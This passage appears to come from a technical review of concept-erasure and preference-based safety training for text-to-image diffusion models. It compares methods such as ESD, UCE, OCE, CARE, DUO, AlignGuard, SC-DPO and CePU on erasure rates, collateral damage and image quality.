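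Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and the notation omits the noisy image and noise level. A constant $m_t$ gives ordinary negative guidance. Safe latent diffusion makes $m_t$ depend on the picture in progress. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as redirecting the guidance when denoising is moving towards the unwanted concept. Otherwise $m_t$ is zero and the picture develops as usual. The method needs a third noise prediction at each step, in addition to the two that classifier-free guidance needs.

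Guided sampling protects only people who run the modified sampler, so a developer who releases a model for download may prefer concept erasure, which changes the weights.

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, does so by fine-tuning. A frozen reference model supplies a target prediction for the forbidden concept:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(\varnothing) - m\,[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(k) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(\varnothing)]$$

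Training then minimises $\|\epsilon_\theta(k) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$. If the original model's noise prediction for one number in the image is 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.13 with the concept, then with $m = 1$ the target is 0.07. Given the concept's name, the trained model therefore makes a prediction that would have led the original model away from the concept. ESD needs only the concept's name, not labelled pictures. But its basic loss has no term for other prompts, so it doesn't prevent training from changing the model's outputs for them.

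### UCE: one equation instead of training

UCE, or unified concept editing, changes only the layers that connect words to the picture. In these cross-attention layers, a matrix $W$ turns the numbers that represent a word into signals for the image. UCE looks for a new matrix $W'$ that treats the forbidden concept as if it were a harmless substitute, or anchor, and treats a list of other concepts as before. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write its objective in a form equivalent to

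$$\min_{W'} \; \|W' C_1 - W C_*\|^2 + \|W' C_0 - W C_0\|^2$$

The columns of $C_1$ represent the forbidden concepts, those of $C_*$ their anchors, and those of $C_0$ the concepts to keep. To erase Snoopy, for example, one might choose "dog" as the anchor and list Mickey among the concepts to keep.

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, so it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

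$$W' = W\,(C_* C_1^\top + C_0 C_0^\top)(C_1 C_1^\top + C_0 C_0^\top)^{-1}$$

whenever the inverse exists. No gradient steps are necessary, and the edit takes a second or two.

The formula also shows how an edit can spread to concepts nobody wanted to change. A matrix maps a mixture of inputs to the same mixture of outputs. Suppose $W'$ meets both aims exactly, and the numbers for some unlisted character are half Snoopy's plus half Mickey's. The signal for that character then moves half as far as Snoopy's did. With a long list of forbidden concepts, the two aims also start to conflict, and the least-squares solution is a compromise that meets neither.

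### How often the erased concept still appears

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested erasure with ordinary prompts such as "A photo of" followed by the concept's name. They erased everyday categories, such as airplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to look for them in 150 pictures per category. The category appeared in 96.1% of pictures before erasure, 26.5% after ESD and 18.5% after UCE. They also show that suppression can be undone, so a low rate in this test doesn't mean the model has lost the concept.

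Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on five categories with a different recogniser. On average, it identified the target in 98.1% of pictures before erasure, 16.2% after ESD and 14.0% after UCE. The rates varied widely between categories. After UCE, the recogniser still found the airplane in 40.3% of pictures but the cat in only 2.4%.

Neither method blocks its target outputs completely. A user who asks a UCE-edited model for ten pictures of an erased object can expect one or two to show it, whereas guided sampling reduced faults to about 1% in its own tests. But the tasks differ, since Yoon and colleagues mostly removed flaws that nobody had requested, while the UCE prompts name the erased object.

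### Damage to neighbouring concepts

In the same five-category test, recognition of the other categories fell from 98.7% to 98.5% after UCE, but to 85.6% after ESD. This fits their update rules, since only UCE's includes a term for concepts to keep.

The test is much harder when the erased and permitted concepts resemble each other. Sun and colleagues, who developed OCE, erased groups of celebrities and measured how often a face recogniser still identified them and 100 other celebrities they wanted to keep. Before erasure, it recognised at least 94% of the celebrities to be erased and 97.5% of the others.

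| Celebrities erased | ESD: erased / others | UCE: erased / others | OCE: erased / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 / 34.9 | 2.5 / 90.9 | 0.6 / 96.9 |
| 50 | 26.2 / 34.5 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 2.7 / 95.9 |
| 100 | 18.8 / 24.2 | 58.7 / 76.8 | 3.4 / 94.4 |

After ESD erased ten celebrities, the model could no longer draw recognisable pictures of most of the 100 celebrities who had not been erased. ESD seems to have damaged celebrity faces in general. UCE preserved the other celebrities better, but it failed to erase its targets as the list grew. With 100 targets, more than half the pictures of them were still recognisable. UCE took 2.1 seconds to process all 100 targets, while ESD took half an hour.

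OCE restricts $W'$, which UCE leaves free, to a rotation of the old matrix, $W' = PW$ with $P^\top P = I$. A rotation keeps the lengths of the columns of $W$ and the angles between them. Sun and colleagues chose it after a small experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving all the numbers in $W$ hardly changed the cat, and rotating the whole matrix slightly changed what the picture showed, but rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They take this as a sign that the model's general ability depends on the angles between columns. An experiment on one cat is weak evidence for this, but OCE's lead in the table is large.

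Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, studied the removal of cartoon characters. The table shows the results of different methods for removing Snoopy. A lower CLIP score for Snoopy means more thorough removal. FID here compares pictures of the other subjects with the original model's, so a lower score is also better.

| Method | Snoopy (CLIP score) | Mickey (FID) | SpongeBob (FID) | Dog (FID) |
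|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.51 | – | – | – |
| Safe latent diffusion | 27.84 | 48.12 | 55.36 | 41.95 |
| MACE, which edits the weights | 20.78 | 118.01 | 111.90 | 43.27 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 2.32 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 4.43 | 7.42 | 1.95 |

Safe latent diffusion barely removed Snoopy and altered everything else. MACE removed Snoopy, but it changed the other cartoon characters far more than it changed dogs.

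Upman and colleagues attribute such damage to visual structure that concepts share. AdaVD and their own method, CARE, both leave the model's weights unchanged and modify the signals inside the cross-attention layers during sampling. To erase Snoopy, for example, AdaVD records the signal $t$ that the word "Snoopy" produces and removes the direction of $t$ from the signals of later prompts. But part of $t$ represents cartoons in general, so AdaVD removes some of that too.

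CARE first records the signals of some concepts to keep. Let $\Sigma$ be a matrix that describes how strong those signals are in each direction, plus a small constant in every direction. CARE removes the direction $d = \Sigma^{-1} t$ instead of $t$, which gives less weight to whatever the kept concepts share with the target.

For example, suppose a concept's signal has two numbers, the first for "cartoon" and the second for "Snoopy in particular". Snoopy's signal is (1, 1) and Mickey's is (1, 0). Removing the direction (1, 1) changes Mickey's signal to (0.5, −0.5), which halves its cartoon component. If the kept concepts make $\Sigma$ equal to 4.5 in the cartoon direction and 0.5 in the other, the direction to remove becomes (0.22, 2). Mickey's signal then changes only to (0.99, −0.11), while Snoopy's becomes (0.88, −0.10), which is roughly a cartoon without Snoopy.

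CARE sometimes protects too much. When Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD, so CARE erased him less thoroughly.

### Concepts without clear borders

Snoopy has one name and one recognisable shape, but violence can mean bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot, and a single forbidden direction can't represent all of these. Cai and colleagues found that existing methods mainly suppress the most obvious form, so a model that no longer generates images of blood may still generate images of gunfights.

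Their remedy uses a set of directions, called prototypes, that represent typical forms of the concept. To find them, they wrote hundreds of pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the concept, generated pictures from both, compared the pictures' CLIP representations and grouped the differences. During generation, the sampler finds the prototype most similar to the user's prompt and applies negative guidance against it. If none is similar enough, it skips the negative guidance.

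They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. For sexual prompts, an automatic classifier flagged 54.5% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 16.4% after ESD and 1.7% with prototypes. For prompts about illegal activity, the figures were 19.4%, 16.7% and 5.5%. ESD did nearly as well as prototypes on violence, at 6.3% against 5.8%. With prototypes, 10.1% of the pictures in the shocking category were still inappropriate.

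## Using preference losses to remove unsafe content

Violence is easier to show in pictures than to describe in words, so several research groups train models on examples to remove it, along with nudity and other content. They use the Diffusion-DPO loss with an unsafe picture as the loser and a safe one as the winner. The researchers decide in advance which picture wins, so nobody compares the two. Although this is the same loss used in preference optimisation, the goal is closer to that of censorship.

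### Why one unwanted picture is not enough

DUO (direct unlearning optimization), a method by Park and colleagues, trains a model on an unwanted picture paired with a preferred one. In their example, the unwanted picture shows a naked woman in a forest, and the preferred one shows the same scene with the woman dressed. If training only raised the model's denoising error on the unwanted picture, the model would get worse at everything in it, including women and trees.

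The gradient shows why this helps. For a pair, it points along $\nabla e^w_\theta - \nabla e^l_\theta$, and each denoising error is a sum over all locations in the image. If both pictures have the same trees and receive the same noise, the trees contribute almost equally to the two terms, and these contributions largely cancel. The remaining gradient comes mostly from the places where the pictures differ.

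The cancellation works only to the extent that the safe and unsafe pictures match. When Park and colleagues generated the safe picture from a reworded prompt, the background and the person often changed too. They therefore made it by editing the unsafe picture with SDEdit. They added noise up to 75% of the maximum level, then denoised the picture with "dressed" as the prompt and negative guidance against "naked". This keeps the rough layout, though fine details can change.

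DUO used 256 pairs for nudity, and a detector checked that each unsafe picture contained nudity and each safe one did not. Using more than 64 pairs made little difference. Datasets of general preferences contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, but their labels are noisy and the two pictures in a pair differ in many ways. In DUO's pairs, the label is nearly always right and the relevant difference is usually obvious.

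Violence took more work to remove than nudity. Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a LoRA adapter for each, and merged the four adapters. In a typical pair, "a man, bleeding" became "a man, in comfort". Even with this extra work, removal was less complete and training was less stable.

### DUO's extra anchor and the choice of beta

Park and colleagues found that the KL penalty built into DPO did not preserve the model well enough. They added a second term:

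$$L_{\text{DUO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \|\epsilon_\theta(x_T) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T)\|^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise. The published formula has a minus sign before the new term, evidently by mistake. The term keeps the trained model's first denoising step close to the reference model's. Pure noise contains no trace of the unsafe picture, so the term interferes little with forgetting it. At a low beta, the model's pictures for ordinary captions became unrecognisable without the term but stayed plausible with it.

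Park and colleagues tried five values of beta from 100 to 2,000. Lower values removed more nudity but changed ordinary pictures more. They measured that change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, on pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise. Below a certain beta, removal barely improves while ordinary pictures change rapidly. Near that point, with beta at 250 or 500, close to 90% of the pictures made from hostile test prompts contained no nudity.

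The best beta depends on the content. For nudity, FID on ordinary captions was 13.59 with beta at 250, compared with 13.52 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. For violence, FID was 13.37 with beta at 1,000 but 18.28 at 500.

These experiments changed the learning rate as well as beta. The learning rate at a beta of 2,000 was a twentieth of that at a beta of 100. The optimiser, Adam, cancels much of the gradient's overall size, so the smaller steps from the lower learning rate may account for part of the trade-off. However, Park and colleagues also found a trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3, where they kept the learning rate fixed.

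### AlignGuard: 723 concepts at once

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach beyond nudity to 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Later papers often call the method SafetyDPO, its earlier name.

The CoProV2 dataset was built without human raters. A language model wrote an unsafe prompt $p_U$ for a concept and then rewrote it as a safe prompt $p_S$. The image model made a picture from each, $x_U$ and $x_S$. The dataset has 23,690 prompt pairs, 15,690 for training and the rest for testing.

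The loss uses each pair of pictures twice:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x_S \succ x_U \mid p_U) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x_S \succ x_U \mid p_S)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". The first term trains the model to produce the safe picture for the unsafe prompt. On its own, this term would reward the model for ignoring prompts, so the second term rewards the safe picture when the prompt describes it.

A single adapter trained on all categories left 16% to 22% of pictures unsafe, depending on the category. Liu and colleagues instead trained one adapter per category and merged them. For each neuron, they counted how often each adapter responded most strongly across 100 unsafe prompts, then copied the weights of the adapter with the highest count. The merged adapter left 4% to 9% of pictures unsafe.

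The table gives their main results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unsafe share is the fraction of pictures flagged by either of two automatic classifiers. I2P is the set of user-written prompts also used to test prototype guidance.

| Method | What it received | Unsafe, CoProV2 | Unsafe, I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.51 | 0.36 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| ESD | 7 category names | 0.22 | 0.25 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
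| UCE | 7 category names | 0.33 | 0.30 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| ESD | 723 concepts | 0.10 | 0.18 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 723 concepts | 0.02 | 0.25 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 15,690 prompt pairs with pictures | 0.07 | 0.11 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard's 0.07 is close to the 0.06 that the same classifiers gave for harmless COCO captions, so little remained for them to detect. The comparison with ESD and UCE is uneven, though, because those methods received only seven names in the runs that worked. When Liu and colleagues gave them all 723 concepts, both models collapsed. UCE's 0.02 comes from a model that could hardly draw what a caption described.

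The concepts help explain the collapse because they include everyday words such as "knife", "cut" and "fight", which also appear in harmless prompts. In AlignGuard's training, each word appears as part of a whole scene, so the model can learn to avoid depicting a stabbing while still generating kitchen scenes.

AlignGuard also reduced the share of unsafe images from 41% to 6% on 200 concepts absent from its training data. The adapter for hate suppressed sexual content better than the adapter for sexual content did, leaving 11% of images unsafe instead of 16%. The adapters may have learned to avoid offensive images in general, as well as the specific categories they were trained on.

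Other groups' tests of AlignGuard found a weaker effect. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured an unsafe share of 0.363 on CoProV2, down from 0.432 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL they measured a fall from 0.482 to 0.448, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.49 to 0.09. In *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a larger reduction, from 31.9% to 10.5%, on sexual prompts from I2P. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but that alone doesn't explain such a wide gap on the same prompts. Others who apply AlignGuard should probably not expect to match the 0.07 its developers achieved.

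### Refusing versus substituting

Language models usually learn to refuse dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues tested two visual equivalents of a refusal as the preferred image in a training pair: a black image, and the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it.

| Winner for an unsafe prompt | FID | CLIP score | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85.38 | 31.22 | 0.21 |
| Unsafe picture with a warning sign | 70.01 | 33.05 | 0.16 |
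| Matched safe picture, first loss term only | 74.82 | 30.78 | 0.16 |
| Matched safe picture, both terms | 70.96 | 32.32 | 0.07 |

The model had clearly not learned to answer unsafe prompts reliably with a black image, because the classifiers still flagged 21% of the pictures as unsafe. It had also got worse at ordinary captions, with an FID of 85.38 compared with the original 69.77.

The argument for matched pairs suggests a reason. A black winner has nothing in common with the loser, so nothing cancels, and training pushes against the trees as hard as against the nudity. The reference model also makes black images very rarely, so the target is far from what the model already produces. The warning sign probably has the opposite problem, because most of the unsafe picture is still visible around the sign and cancels, so the model learns little about what was wrong. That would explain why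 this version removed less unsafe content than the matched pairs did but kept ordinary pictures slightly closer to the original.

So with this loss, substitution is easier to teach than refusal, but that doesn't make substitution better for users. The experiment did not compare AlignGuard with a filter, which can withhold a finished picture and show a message without training the image model. The experiment also covers only one base model, and Liu and colleagues don't describe tuning the training separately for the black image or the warning sign.

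Liu and colleagues' test of dataset size is harder to interpret. With 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data, the unsafe shares were 0.10, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.07. The CLIP score was near 27 for the three smaller sets and 32.32 for the full set. They conclude that more data helps. The full dataset did give the best result, but the smallest set removed more unsafe content than the next two, so the results don't show a steady improvement with more data.

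### Combining taste and safety in one reward

AlignGuard trains on safety alone, and picture quality can suffer. Ruan and colleagues try to improve both with safety-constrained DPO (SC-DPO), which scores each picture as

$$R_\lambda(x) = R(x) - \lambda\, C(x)$$

where $R$ is the PickScore and $C$ is a safety cost from a second network. They trained that network on 80,000 image pairs that GPT-4o had labelled for harm. In each preference pair, the picture with the higher $R_\lambda$ becomes the winner.

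An unsafe picture can therefore still win if it is attractive enough, which a ban would not allow. If its safety cost is 4 points higher and $\lambda$ is 0.15, it wins whenever its $R$ is more than 0.6 points higher.

Since DPO doesn't use the size of the winner's lead, raising $\lambda$ changes nothing for a pair that the safe picture already wins. This fits Ruan and colleagues' results, in which raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the unsafe share on I2P from 26.0% to 22.1%, but raising it again to 0.25 only cut it to 21.5%. The second increase also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 26.46 to 25.97.

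SC-DPO's training set has 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 ordinary pairs from Pick-a-Pic. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.16 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, −0.11 for AlignGuard and 0.28 for SC-DPO. The ordinary pairs probably account for much of that difference. SC-DPO reduced the unsafe share from 31.9% to 4.4% for sexual prompts from I2P, but the share rose from 10.2% to 19.8% for prompts about illegal activity. Ruan and colleagues think this rise may be because the training data contained few such examples.

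### Different limits for different users

A single $\lambda$ still sets the same limits for every user. Lei and colleagues object that a medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want blocked. Their method, personalised safety alignment (PSA), gives the image model a description of the user as an additional input.

Lei and colleagues had no suitable records of real users, so they simulated 1,000. A program sampled attributes such as age, religion and state of health, and GPT-4.1-mini inferred which kinds of content each person would accept. For an unsafe prompt, the safe picture is labelled as preferred if the user bans the concept, and the unsafe picture if the user allows it, so the same pair can have opposite labels for two people. They leave illegal content, copyright infringement and political content out of the personal settings, and recommend a fixed minimum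 standard for everyone.

The label for permissive users trains the model to favour the unsafe picture in a pair, whereas lifting a ban would only restore the original odds between the two. Even so, 39.0% of the pictures produced under the most permissive of five test profiles were unsafe, compared with 58.0% for the original SDXL. Some of the restrictions learned from other users or concepts evidently carried over. The strictest profile reduced the share to 9.6%, but its aesthetic score was 5.51, compared with 6.05 for the most permissive profile and 5.90 for the original.

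GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether each picture respected the user's own limits. On SDXL, 68.4% of PSA's pictures did, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, AlignGuard with a language model rewriting prompts for each user. Nearly a third of PSA's pictures therefore broke the simulated user's limits, and real people may be less consistent than simulated ones.

### What happens to ordinary pictures

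Most of these papers use FID and CLIP score to measure damage to harmless pictures. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that both measures miss the errors a user would notice, such as two vases where the prompt asked for three. They used TIFA, a benchmark in which a vision model answers 25,829 questions about pictures generated from 4,081 prompts.

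Their clearest example is DES, a safety method that retrains the text encoder. It improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered the CLIP score only from 26.5 to 25.5. But its overall TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and its score on food questions fell from 84.1 to 71.1.

Most of the methods tested are not preference methods, but AlignGuard is one. It lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9. The score fell most on questions about activities, from 72.3 to 66.9, and rose slightly on counting. The drop on activities may be because training against fights and assaults also affects how the model draws people in action.

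"Illusion" is too strong a word for AlignGuard, because the older measures understated the loss in how well images matched their prompts but did not hide it. Liu and colleagues had already reported a fall in CLIP score of about 2.5% on this model, while the TIFA score fell by about 4%. Yousaf and colleagues' own method scored 75.7 on TIFA, so it did no better on this measure, but it produced far fewer unsafe pictures for hostile prompts (12.2% compared with 36.5%).

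### Models that need only a few steps

Many people now use distilled models, which imitate a slower model in two to eight denoising steps. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the usual preference loss measures the wrong error for these models.

In an ordinary diffusion model, the squared error of the guess at the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, is a fixed multiple of the denoising error at each noise level:

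$$\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2 = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t^2}\, \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$$

A larger denoising error always means a worse guess of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$. Some distilled models output a mixture of the noisy image and this guess, $f_\theta(x_t) = a_t x_t + b_t \hat{x}_0$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed for each noise level. For these models, the denoising error does not measure the error of the actual output.

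These models learn to give the same final picture from neighbouring noise levels. Patel and colleagues' method, CePU, therefore replaces the denoising error with a consistency error:

$$\|f_\theta(x_t) - f_\theta(x_{t'})\|^2$$

Here $x_{t'}$ is a slightly less noisy version of $x_t$, made from the same picture and noise. Training lowers this error for the winner and raises it for the loser, relative to the reference model. A second term keeps the output for safe prompts close to the reference model's. The derivation drops some terms that link different noise levels, and Patel and colleagues call the result a heuristic.

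In one test they removed the actor Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a four-step model, and used a face recogniser to check the results.

| Method | Jolie recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0 | 8.6 |
| DUO | 0 | 26.2 |
| AlignGuard | 0 | 32.8 |
| CePU | 0 | 55.1 |

Every method made this model forget Jolie, but the older losses also destroyed much of what it should keep. Some of CePU's advantage may come from its second term, which plain Diffusion-DPO lacks. On an earlier version of the same model, none of the preference methods removed Jolie completely. CePU left her recognisable in 18.8% of pictures, compared with 34.4% for AlignGuard, but AlignGuard kept more of the other celebrities (54.3% against 49.6%).

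The older losses also removed most nudity from SD-Turbo, another few-step model. On I2P prompts, a detector found 308 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 26 after DUO, 9 after AlignGuard and 3 after CePU. CePU takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, whereas cleaning the slower model and distilling it again can take 32 GPU hours or more.

Patel and colleagues also consider removing objects, where pairs make little sense. A dressed person is a natural replacement for a naked one, but a golf ball has no natural replacement. They dropped the winner from the preference term and kept the second term, which they applied to pictures of objects the model should remember. Averaged over ten kinds of object, recognition of the removed object fell from 64.1% to 0, while recognition of the others fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%. An unwanted picture is ambiguous by itself, but a separate set of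 things to keep can resolve the ambiguity, as a matched winner can.

### Censored, aligned or answering a different request

Liu and colleagues describe their result as safety alignment. Under the definition of censoring, a hard ban would keep every permitted picture that the original model makes for a prompt, in the original proportions. About half the original model's pictures for the unsafe prompts in CoProV2 pass the classifiers, so a ban based on those classifiers would roughly double the probability of each picture that passes. AlignGuard instead trains the model towards pictures made from a different prompt, and treats the picture from the unsafe prompt as the loser whether or not a classifier would flag it.

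The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the classifiers miss a lot of unsafe content. Lei and colleagues used a vision-language model with a broader definition of harm, and it flagged 86% of the images generated from CoProV2's unsafe prompts. If few of the original images are acceptable, a ban and a substitution both have to replace nearly all of them.

The case for calling these models aligned is strongest when the user didn't ask for anything unsafe. Patel and colleagues show that few-step models can produce nudity from prompts that don't mention it, such as one for an enraged woman in the style of two painters. Someone who types that prompt and gets a picture of a clothed, angry woman has what they asked for. A refusal would be less useful, and on a downloaded model it would just be a blank picture.

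The other view fits deliberate requests better. One of CoProV2's unsafe prompts is "Angry workers fighting police on the street", a scene a newspaper illustrator could reasonably want. Liu and colleagues had the language model write the safe version by turning the core idea into "a very positive statement", and allowed the new sentence to mean the opposite of the original. An illustrator using an AlignGuard model might get a peaceful crowd without being told that the model had changed the subject. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their first loss term encourages pictures that don't follow the prompt. The word "preference" is also misleading, because the illustrator would have preferred the image that training treats as the loser.

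When nudity would have appeared without the user asking for it, such a model behaves much like a censored one, and most users would probably be content with the result. If the user deliberately asks for nudity, the model generates something other than what they requested. A hosted service can at least check the prompt separately and tell the user about the change, but someone who downloads the model gets only the substituted picture.
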